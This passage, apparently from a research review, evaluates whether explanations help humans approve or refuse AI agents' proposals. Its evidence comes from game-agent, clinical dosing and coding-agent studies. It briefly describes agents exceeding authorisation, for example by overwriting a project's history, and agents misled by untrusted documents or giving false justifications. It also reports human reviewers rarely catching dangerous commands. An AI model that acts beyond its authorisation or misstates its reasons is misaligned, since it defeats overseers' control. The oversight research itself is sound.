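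| Right decisions | 84 | 86 |

With the display, the overseer's accuracy rises from 84% to 86%, but the overseer also approves four more bad actions. Approving every action would give 80% accuracy, so neither figure is very impressive.

Whether the display is worth having depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If an approved bad action does harm M and a needless refusal does harm R, the display reduces the total harm only if 12M + 2R < 8M + 8R, or M < 1.5R. If a bad action could injure someone and a needless refusal only delays a parcel, this display has made oversight worse.

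Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Let H be the share of bad proposals that the overseer refuses and F the share of good ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Without the display, H is 0.6, F is 0.1 and d′ is 1.53. With it, H is 0.4, F is 0.025 and d′ is 1.71. The overseer has become slightly better at telling bad proposals from good ones but much readier to approve. If they had kept refusing 10% of the good proposals, the same model predicts that they would have caught about 13 of the 20 bad ones. In that case it would make more sense to train the overseer to be more suspicious than to remove the display.

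Over-reliance means accepting an agent's proposal when it is wrong, as in the rise from 8 missed errors to 12. Most experiments with game-playing agents have not measured it, because participants did not have to approve or refuse anything.

### Picking the better agent

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people notice an agent that does well for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Breakout frame to encode the move an expert agent would most probably make. They trained one agent with these hints and a control agent with random values in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

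They then showed 31 students a video of each agent, followed by the same videos with saliency maps, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| the control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| the agent trained on hints | 15 | 8 |
| can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 students also correctly named the hint pixels as the main thing the faulty agent used, which the videos alone had not shown them. But everyone saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look. The fault was unusually easy to display because the hints sat in their own strip of the screen, yet 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the control agent.

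Olson and colleagues' counterfactual images helped with a similar task. In both studies, people compared two agents over many moments of play rather than judging a single proposal.

### Solving chess puzzles with a map

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map made using SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' score, or Iyer and colleagues' score.

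| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| none | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper's text contradicts the last row. It describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but in the table players solved less than half as many puzzles with these maps as with no map, and took about 25 seconds longer. The introduction also claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure matches the table's results for either older method. The paper gives no significance tests and does not report how many answers each kind of map received.

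If the table is right, a poor map is far worse than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the solution.

The result for SARFA is the best evidence that a feature display can improve someone's own choice of action. However, the maps explained moves by Stockfish, which is much stronger than these players and would rarely get such a puzzle wrong, so a map of the pieces behind its move hinted at the right answer. If the program had chosen a losing move, an equally clear map might have drawn players towards the mistake. The study doesn't cover that case, and an overseer needs to know how the display affects decisions when the proposed action is bad as well as when it is good.

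### Splitting a Q-value into kinds of reward

Saliency maps leave out why a feature matters to the agent, and reward decomposition can supply part of the answer. If R_c is the reward of kind c, the agent learns a separate value Q_c for each kind, and its ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

After each step, the training software updates every part with the same rule:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)].

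Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the agent will take there. Every part uses the same a′. If each part used the next action that was best by its own estimate, the collision estimate might assume cautious behaviour while the delivery estimate assumed reckless behaviour, and adding them would not give the value of either.

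Suppose the delivery robot earns reward for deliveries and loses it for collisions. In its usual situation, with the door open, a person in the corridor and the battery low, the display could show these bars:

| Kind of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliveries | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| collisions | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The overseer learns that the robot expects to do better on deliveries by going right, but to lose more through collisions than it would gain. Because the robot chooses by adding up these numbers, the bars show exactly what the choice was based on. They don't show which readings produced the −2.5, so the overseer also needs a saliency map of the collision estimate, which would highlight the person.

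The bars can still show inaccurate predictions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent sometimes attacked friendly targets at random, and the update rule included the penalties for those attacks in its estimates. The trained agent no longer attacked at random, but the bars still included those penalties. If a robot had bumped into people while exploring, its bars could similarly overstate the expected penalty for collisions.

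### Describing and predicting a game agent

Anderson and colleagues first reported an experiment with this agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The 124 participants had no background in AI. The agent controlled a tank and chose which of four areas of a map to attack. One group of participants saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. To make the saliency maps, the software changed one property of an object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30%, and measured the effect on each reward bar.

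Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they saw the game, predicted the agent's target and gave a reason. They saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation only after answering. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small additions and deductions for details.

Only the group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The published sums of squares imply a gap of about 23 points, equivalent to nearly one of the four ideas. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The equivalent result for saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086).

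The reward bars helped people notice specific things about the agent. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Thirteen people added that it was looking ahead to its future score, and 9 of them had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed the agent's exaggerated fear of harming its own side had seen the bars. This is encouraging for oversight, because the fear was a real flaw in the agent's estimates that its choices alone did not reveal.

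Prediction went less well. Four of the agent's choices were easy enough that at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted them. At two other decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, accuracy was lowest in the group with both displays and highest in the group with neither. At decision 6, for example, one person with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both displays tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target.

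The reward bars seemed to help people predict the agent's choice when it ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. At one such decision, only 19 people predicted the agent's choice, and 13 of them were in the groups that saw the bars. None of the agent's six kinds of reward covered enemy tanks, so someone who had studied the bars could work out that destroying a tank earned nothing. But about half of all participants had the bars, so 13 out of 19 is weak evidence.

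These predictions are only indirect evidence about approval, because participants made each one before seeing the explanation for that decision. The results reflect what people had learned from earlier explanations, whereas an overseer would see the display while deciding. The researchers also found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes overseers will learn an agent's habits from its displays.

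### The effort of reading a display

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes. Some of it is unavoidable because predicting what an agent will do is hard in itself, and some goes into learning what the display means. Psychologists call the rest extraneous load, which includes the effort of searching for the part of the display that matters. That effort leaves the overseer with less attention for the proposal.

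Anderson and colleagues measured load with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and time pressure. People who saw reward bars reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps.

At every decision, the group with both displays took longer than the group with no explanation, and the extra time exceeded the sum of the delays from each display alone. People had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

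Some of the overload probably came from the number of pictures, so it may not show that maps and bars interfere with each other. People with both displays could open up to four rows of saliency maps, while people with maps alone had one row. The researchers recommend giving explanations only when people ask for them. That seems sensible for easy decisions, but it is riskier for an overseer, who may not ask for an explanation of a bad proposal that looks routine.

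### Dosing advice for intensive-care doctors

Medical studies come closer to the overseer's position because a professional receives a recommendation and must decide what to do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system trained on the records of 17,083 patients.

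Each doctor did four practice cases and then 12 more from a set of 24 patients. For each case, they saw either the patient's data alone or the data plus one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the five most important features. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patients and measured how much the extra information changed the doses in either direction.

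| Extra information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with features | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed the doctors' prescriptions significantly, but adding the features did not increase its influence. The doctors took 83 seconds per case with the features and 79 seconds with the AI's doses alone, which was not a significant difference.

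The list of features did not make the advice more persuasive, which someone worried about over-reliance might welcome. It may still have affected the quality of the decisions. If it led doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, the average change could have stayed the same. The researchers could not check this because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

The list also explained the recommendations poorly. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to one of 750 groups of similar patients and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. The list showed the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Suppose nearly every group had an average temperature of 37°C. For a patient with that temperature, the list would rank temperature near the top, even though it had almost no effect on the choice of group or dose. Several doctors said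 the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. A method that measured how each feature affected the recommended dose might have been more useful to them.

On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 on average and senior doctors at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. This matters because researchers often evaluate a display only by asking people whether it is useful.

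*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that explains agents in a strategy game through counts that players understand, such as the number of enemy barracks. The tool draws an arrow from one count to another if it estimates that changing the first would affect how the second changes. In a small study, experts found the tool useful for inspecting the agent's broad strategy. The paper describes this study as exploratory and qualitative, so it supports further work on the tool but does not show that the experts would make better decisions with it.

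### Refusing unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals directly. The researchers placed 38 physicians in a simulated intensive-care room with a patient mannequin, medical charts and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients, the physician chose doses, saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

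Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe because they involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose themselves.

The physicians could clearly tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, although the researchers acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses may have made physicians more likely to stop the unsafe ones. Unsafe recommendations were also common in the experiment. If only 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped each kind at the same rate as in the experiment, they would stop about 8 unsafe and 287 safe recommendations out of 1,000. With about 35 false alarms for every unsafe recommendation stopped, it would be hard to keep physicians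 alert or to persuade a hospital to keep the system.

Physicians who reject a recommendation may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

If a doctor first chose 100 ml per hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the influence would be 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. With only 38 physicians, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests a risk when overseers correct actions as well as refuse them, because the action they substitute may lie partway towards the bad proposal.

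Every recommendation came with four explanations: the difference in Q-value from other doses, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important features, and the most influential training examples. Because physicians always saw these, the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped them stop unsafe doses. The researchers also wrote the recommendations and explanations instead of taking them from a real agent.

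Eye-tracking gives some indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of these physicians looked. Their gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of this difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This was no clear difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

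The simplest interpretation is that physicians recognised extreme doses without needing the explanations. Explanations might matter more for subtle errors, but the experiment included none. The eye-tracking study gives another reason to distrust ratings. Relative to the space each explanation took up, physicians looked most at the training examples, which they rated the least useful of the four explanations, and least at the list of features.

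### When an explanation makes bad advice persuasive

In other experiments, doctors rejected bad advice much less often. In the dosing study, Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. They also cite a test of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop doctors from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations.

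A non-medical experiment that they discuss suggests one way this could happen. People moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. They may have been reassured by having an explanation, without examining its content. If overseers respond the same way, even a perfectly faithful saliency map could increase over-reliance, because its effect would not depend on what it highlighted.

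Explanations can help people whose own knowledge is limited. Nagendran and colleagues report that physicians who were not specialists in reading chest X-rays became more accurate when AI advice included explanations. According to the study's title, however, the advice was correct, the same favourable condition as in the chess puzzles.

### Telling people which feature needs attention

An overseer who corrects an agent has to supply a better action, and may need to know which part of the situation the agent has misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this with a robot that learns from demonstrations. In one example, a person repeatedly shows the robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't determine whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets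 to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

They describe the demonstrations with this formula:

P(τ) ∝ exp[Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)].

P(τ) is the probability that the person demonstrates the path τ. For each feature i, φᵢ(τ) measures the feature along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about θᵢ. The software looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then reports, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.

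In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after such a message than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. This is promising for overseers who correct actions. But the message identifies a feature the robot is unsure about, whereas an attribution identifies one that influenced its choice, and an agent may rely heavily on a feature it has misunderstood.

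Naming one feature could also draw attention away from the others. Someone concentrating on the laptop might let the cup tilt. Merker and colleagues allow for uneven attention by keeping the original demonstrations and weighting each set by the features people focused on. An overseer who replaces a single action has no earlier set to use, so the display should repeat the other requirements alongside the feature it names.

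### The case for displays and the case against

The argument for displays is that they can reveal what behaviour doesn't. Two agents played Breakout the same way, and only the maps showed that one of them relied on hints. The reward bars showed that the tank agent wrongly predicted danger, which its choices did not reveal. This evidence comes from tasks in which people compare agents or describe how one works, with time to look at several examples. The chess result extends the argument to choosing a move, provided that the agent is right.

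However, seeing the important features behind an agent's proposal did not help anyone in these experiments make fewer mistakes about whether to approve it. In the dosing studies, a list of features did not change how far doctors followed the advice, and doctors did not clearly consult the explanations more when the dose was unsafe. In the tank game, a crowded display sometimes made people's predictions worse. These results do not show that a good attribution would fail in live approval, because the dosing list was poor and the tank game's explanations came after the predictions.

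Much of the disagreement depends on why the bad proposals are bad. If the robot proposes going left because its door sensor wrongly registers an open door, highlighting the sensor shows the overseer what to check. If the floor behind the door is wet and the robot has no sensor for that, the same highlight makes a dangerous proposal look well founded. A display could therefore help overseers refuse proposals based on faulty readings but make them worse at refusing proposals that overlook something the robot can't sense, and an experiment that mixed the two might find no effect.

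A better experiment would include both kinds of fault and record them separately. It would randomly assign overseers to see the proposal alone, the proposal with its real highlights, or the proposal with highlights taken from a different state. If the mismatched highlights increased approvals as much as the real ones, people would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The researchers would count how many bad and how many good proposals overseers refused, and measure how long they took to decide.

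Such an experiment would need about 95 bad proposals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40% in the share that overseers refuse. It would need more if each person judged several. Getting 95 bad proposals would take about 475 proposals per condition if 20% were bad, and about 9,500 if only 1% were. Researchers could plant extra faults to reduce these totals, but people who see a bad proposal every few minutes will probably be more watchful than overseers who see one a month.

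## Language-model agents that ask for approval

People who supervise language-model agents may see an approval prompt every few minutes. The agent reads some text, proposes a tool call, such as sending a file or running a command, and waits for a person to approve or refuse it. A tool call consists of the tool's name and the values it needs, called arguments, such as a file and a recipient.

The state is all the text the model receives before it proposes a tool call, known as the context. The most useful features to show an overseer are passages with an identifiable source, such as the user's instruction, a retrieved document, an earlier tool result or a note saved from a previous task.

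In a hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to send the signed lease to the accountant. The agent proposes the tool "send file" with the lease and the accountant's address as arguments. The designers can test each passage in the agent's input the same way they would test the delivery robot's readings, by removing or altering it and running the agent again, but they should measure its effect on the choice of tool and on each argument separately. Removing the user's instruction would probably make the agent unlikely to send anything, but removing the document that contains the address would mainly affect the recipient.

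### The same address in two documents

Suppose the accountant's address appears in a staff directory and on last year's invoice. The agent picks it with these probabilities:

| Documents in the context | Probability of the accountant's address |
|---|---|
| both | 0.9 |
| directory only | 0.9 |
| invoice only | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 |

Either document is enough on its own, as with the robot's two door sensors, so removing one at a time gives each a score of 0. Shapley values split the rise of 0.8 equally, giving each document 0.4.

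The Shapley values would be the same if the agent needed both documents to find the address. An interaction score separates the two cases:

I = v(both) − v(directory only) − v(invoice only) + v(neither),

where v is the probability of the address. In the example, I is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If the agent needed both documents, it would be 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8. A negative score means that the documents can replace each other, so the display could tell the overseer that either one is enough.

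The overseer should not treat the two documents as independent confirmation, because someone may have copied the address from the invoice into the directory. The scores don't show which document the agent would follow if the addresses differed. The designers can find out by changing the address in one document and running the agent again.

### Influence without permission

A passage can influence an action without authorising it. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks a coding agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's history. An attribution method could correctly highlight the user's request, even though the user never asked the agent to overwrite the history.

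In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks to test whether agents act on evidence that has no authority over the decision. Each task has eight removable passages and three scored targets, which are the tool and two arguments. They labelled every passage separately for each target. A passage is valid if it comes from an authorised source and supports the correct answer, and invalid if it comes from an unauthorised source and offers a competing answer. Most other passages are neutral. For example, an outdated email address is neutral for the decision to send an email but invalid for the choice of recipient.

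They score a target by how strongly the model supports its exact text:

v = Σ ln[qₜ / (1 − qₜ)].

Here qₜ is the probability the model assigns to the target's t-th token (a word or piece of a word), given the context and the target's earlier tokens. If the accountant's address were a single token, a probability of 0.9 would score 2.2 and 0.1 would score −2.2. Real addresses have several tokens, and the total depends on how many, so the researchers compare scores only for the same target in different contexts.

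Their main test adds one statement to the context and changes only a line that marks its source as trusted or untrusted. The prompt also tells the model which kinds of source may decide the answer. Five open models, the largest of them Llama-3.3-70B, gave these shares of wrong answers:

| Added statement | Marked trusted | Marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| supports the correct answer | 5.7% | 6.0% |
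| offers a competing answer | 12.2% | 9.5% |

The models were wrong 6.7% of the time without any added statement and 9.5% of the time with an untrusted competing statement, even though the prompt had ruled out such sources. When the researchers removed that rule, the error rate with an untrusted statement rose to 14.9%. The rule helped some models a great deal, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did no better with it.

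Changing the source marker changed the tool or argument in 5.4% of the competing cases and 1.7% of the supporting ones. Marking the competing statement as untrusted turned a wrong answer into a correct one in 4.0% of cases and a correct answer into a wrong one in 1.2%. The 5.4% is therefore not an error rate, since most of these changes show the models responding sensibly to the marker.

Untrusted text can also supply the right answer. In another test, Liao and colleagues removed one valid passage, and two of the models then got 58.7% of the targets wrong. Restoring the passage as trusted evidence cut the error rate to 6.1%, and presenting it as an external note without authority cut it to 7.7%. An agent might therefore take the accountant's address from an old invoice almost as readily as from the directory. The overseer couldn't tell from the correct address alone which source the agent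 had used, and the audit would label the invoice neutral because it doesn't offer a competing answer.

### Evidence that matters only when something else is missing

An invalid passage may have no visible effect until a valid one is removed. Liao and colleagues tested for this by running four of the models on three versions of each context: the full context, the context without one valid passage, and the context without that passage or any of the invalid ones. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with the first version, wrong with the second and right again with the third.

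In one of these cases, which involved airline baggage, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. The model's answer was two with the full context, four when the user's current authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. An overseer who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that the old preference could change it.

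The researchers designed these tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so the 2.4% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents make this mistake. The test also removes all the invalid passages together, so it can't show which one caused the error. The context may also have no clear right answer once the valid passage is gone.

They also scored all 256 combinations of the eight passages and calculated interactions among up to three passages at a time. Interactions that included an invalid passage made up 34.5% of the total strength, compared with 28.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. Several checks support this result, but one changes what it means:

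- **Labels:** three outside annotators relabelled the passages for 300 targets. They agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a passage was invalid, and their consensus labels still gave a higher share than shuffled ones.
- **Order:** presenting the passages in a different order changed the share by about one percentage point at most.
- **Role:** when the researchers compared invalid passages with others that played the same competing role, the result reversed. The other passages had a share of 36.3%, against 34.5% for the invalid ones.

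The last check suggests that invalid passages stand out in these interactions because they contain a competing answer, not because they lack authority. The main test changes only the source marker, so it provides better evidence about authority.

In another check, on 90 targets, the researchers replaced passages with placeholders instead of deleting them. The average share barely changed, from 35.8% to 35.3%, but the share for individual targets changed by 7.4 percentage points on average. This check matters more for a display about a single proposal, because its designers would need to confirm that the explanation does not depend on how they remove a passage.

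The method also needs the probabilities of particular tokens, which many commercial models do not provide. The models in the audit are much weaker than the leading agents of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to those agents.

### Rewording the documents and running the agent again

Deleting the directory and the invoice shows that they supplied the address, but the agent is supposed to get the address from a document. An overseer may be more concerned about whether a document also supplied the decision to send the file. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test for this without access to the model's probabilities. Their method works as follows:

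1. Keep the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged.
2. Use a language model to reword all the tool results, including retrieved documents, so that they keep their facts but lose their force as instructions. For example, "Send the lease to this address" might become "The text requests the lease at this address."
3. Run the agent again on the reworded context.
4. Check whether it proposes an equivalent tool call. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

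If the agent no longer proposes the call after the rewording, the software attributes the call to the documents rather than the user and blocks it. Suppose the user had asked only for a summary of the invoice, but the agent proposed sending the lease because the invoice contained an instruction to send it. That proposal should disappear after the rewording, but it should remain if the user had asked the agent to send the lease.

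Task completion is an indirect measure of reliability, since wrongly blocking a call can stop the agent from finishing. On tasks with no misleading text, Llama-3.3-70B completed 54% with the test and 60% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more tasks with the test (67%) than without it (58%), which shows that completion is only a rough guide to whether the attribution is correct. In another comparison, with GPT-4.1-mini, completion fell from 71% to 65% when the test required identical arguments instead of using a judge, probably because harmless differences in wording made some legitimate calls look suspicious.

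Errors are more likely in long tasks because every legitimate call has to pass its own test. In travel tasks that needed up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20%. He and colleagues suggest asking the user about flagged calls instead of blocking them. That seems sensible if flags are rare, but overseers could learn to ignore flags if false alarms are frequent.

The test is less useful when the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. The list is then supposed to determine the action, so the test can't show whether someone has added an unwanted item to it.

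### The agent's own reasons

An agent can state its reason, for example, "I used the address in the staff directory." This is easier to read than a set of scores and could mention a purpose that the scores would not show. But the agent could write the same sentence even if the directory had no effect on its proposal.

Designers can test an agent's stated reason by changing the context. Suppose the agent says it took an address from the directory, and the same address is on the invoice. Designers can put a different address in the directory and leave the invoice unchanged. If the agent keeps choosing the old address, the directory probably didn't determine its choice. If it switches to the new one, the explanation passes the test, although the agent might rely on the directory only when the two addresses differ. This is a better test than removing the directory, because the agent would then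 still find the address on the invoice, and a true explanation could look false.

If the agent has already written the address in its reasoning, removing the directory may have no effect because the agent can copy the address from its own text. The designers also have to delete that reasoning and let the agent write it again. The method used by He and colleagues keeps the agent's messages from earlier steps, so it may miss the influence of a document whose contents the agent has already repeated.

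He et al. don't use the agent's explanations, because an agent misled by a document can invent a convincing justification for its actions. Anthropic made a similar choice for its coding agent, Claude Code. An automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action.

Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, and the reviewer then did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More explanation may therefore not lead to better review, but the comparison added both kinds of text at once, and the reviewer was a model rather than a person. The comparison also doesn't show how often the agent's stated reasons were false. A display for people could still include the agent's reason, as long as it labels the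 reason as the agent's own account and shows any test results beside it.

### How carefully people review prompts

None of these explanations will help an overseer who approves the prompt without reading it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an earlier figure from the company was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe.

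A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

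Anthropic published these results in a post explaining why it was replacing most prompts with automated review, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, a 5% refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands is alarming. Adding highlighted passages to every prompt could make the problem worse by giving people more to read.

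People seem to review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people might also judge a whole course of action more readily than a single command.

### Showing what the action would complete

An approval prompt about one action can leave out the fact that makes the action unacceptable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent first copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

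The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The approval prompt does not show the user's restriction, how the agent made the file, or how the two are connected. Highlighting the passages that led to the proposal might not help either. The request to send something to the auditor could be the main reason for the action, but highlighting it would not reveal the file's contents.

Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the approval buttons, a short statement describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The overseer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The interface doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the user's restriction, so the overseer has to decide.

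The information comes from software that records every tool call and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. This record shows where the data came from but does not attribute the agent's choice to particular inputs. The tracking is deliberately cautious, so a new file's history includes everything the agent used to make it, whether or not the agent copied all of it. For example, the history of a file of totals would include the raw rows, and the overseer might need to inspect the evidence to see whether the file contained those rows.

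Hossain and colleagues tested the interface with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe proposals.

| Display | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| description with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| arguments, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
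| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People became better at telling bad proposals from good ones, not just more willing to refuse. With everyone's answers pooled, d′, which measures this ability, rises from 1.26 with the short description to 1.60 with the full log and 1.77 with the new interface. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information missing from the short description.

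The benefit of organising that information is less certain. The new interface contained the same facts as the log, and the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with it (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The study therefore can't rule out that the new interface made no difference or was slightly worse. People decided about five seconds faster with it. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step account.

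They also warn that a confident but incorrect summary could lead people to trust the software too much. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study does not measure this risk. In a separate test of 120 violations, the software detected 107, missed seven and marked the other six as undecided. An overseer might approve one of the missed cases because the summary mentioned no problem. The researchers recommend testing people with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. They also propose sending undecided cases to the overseer with the missing evidence clearly identified, instead of blocking them automatically.

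Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habitual approval to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary the share of unsafe proposals.
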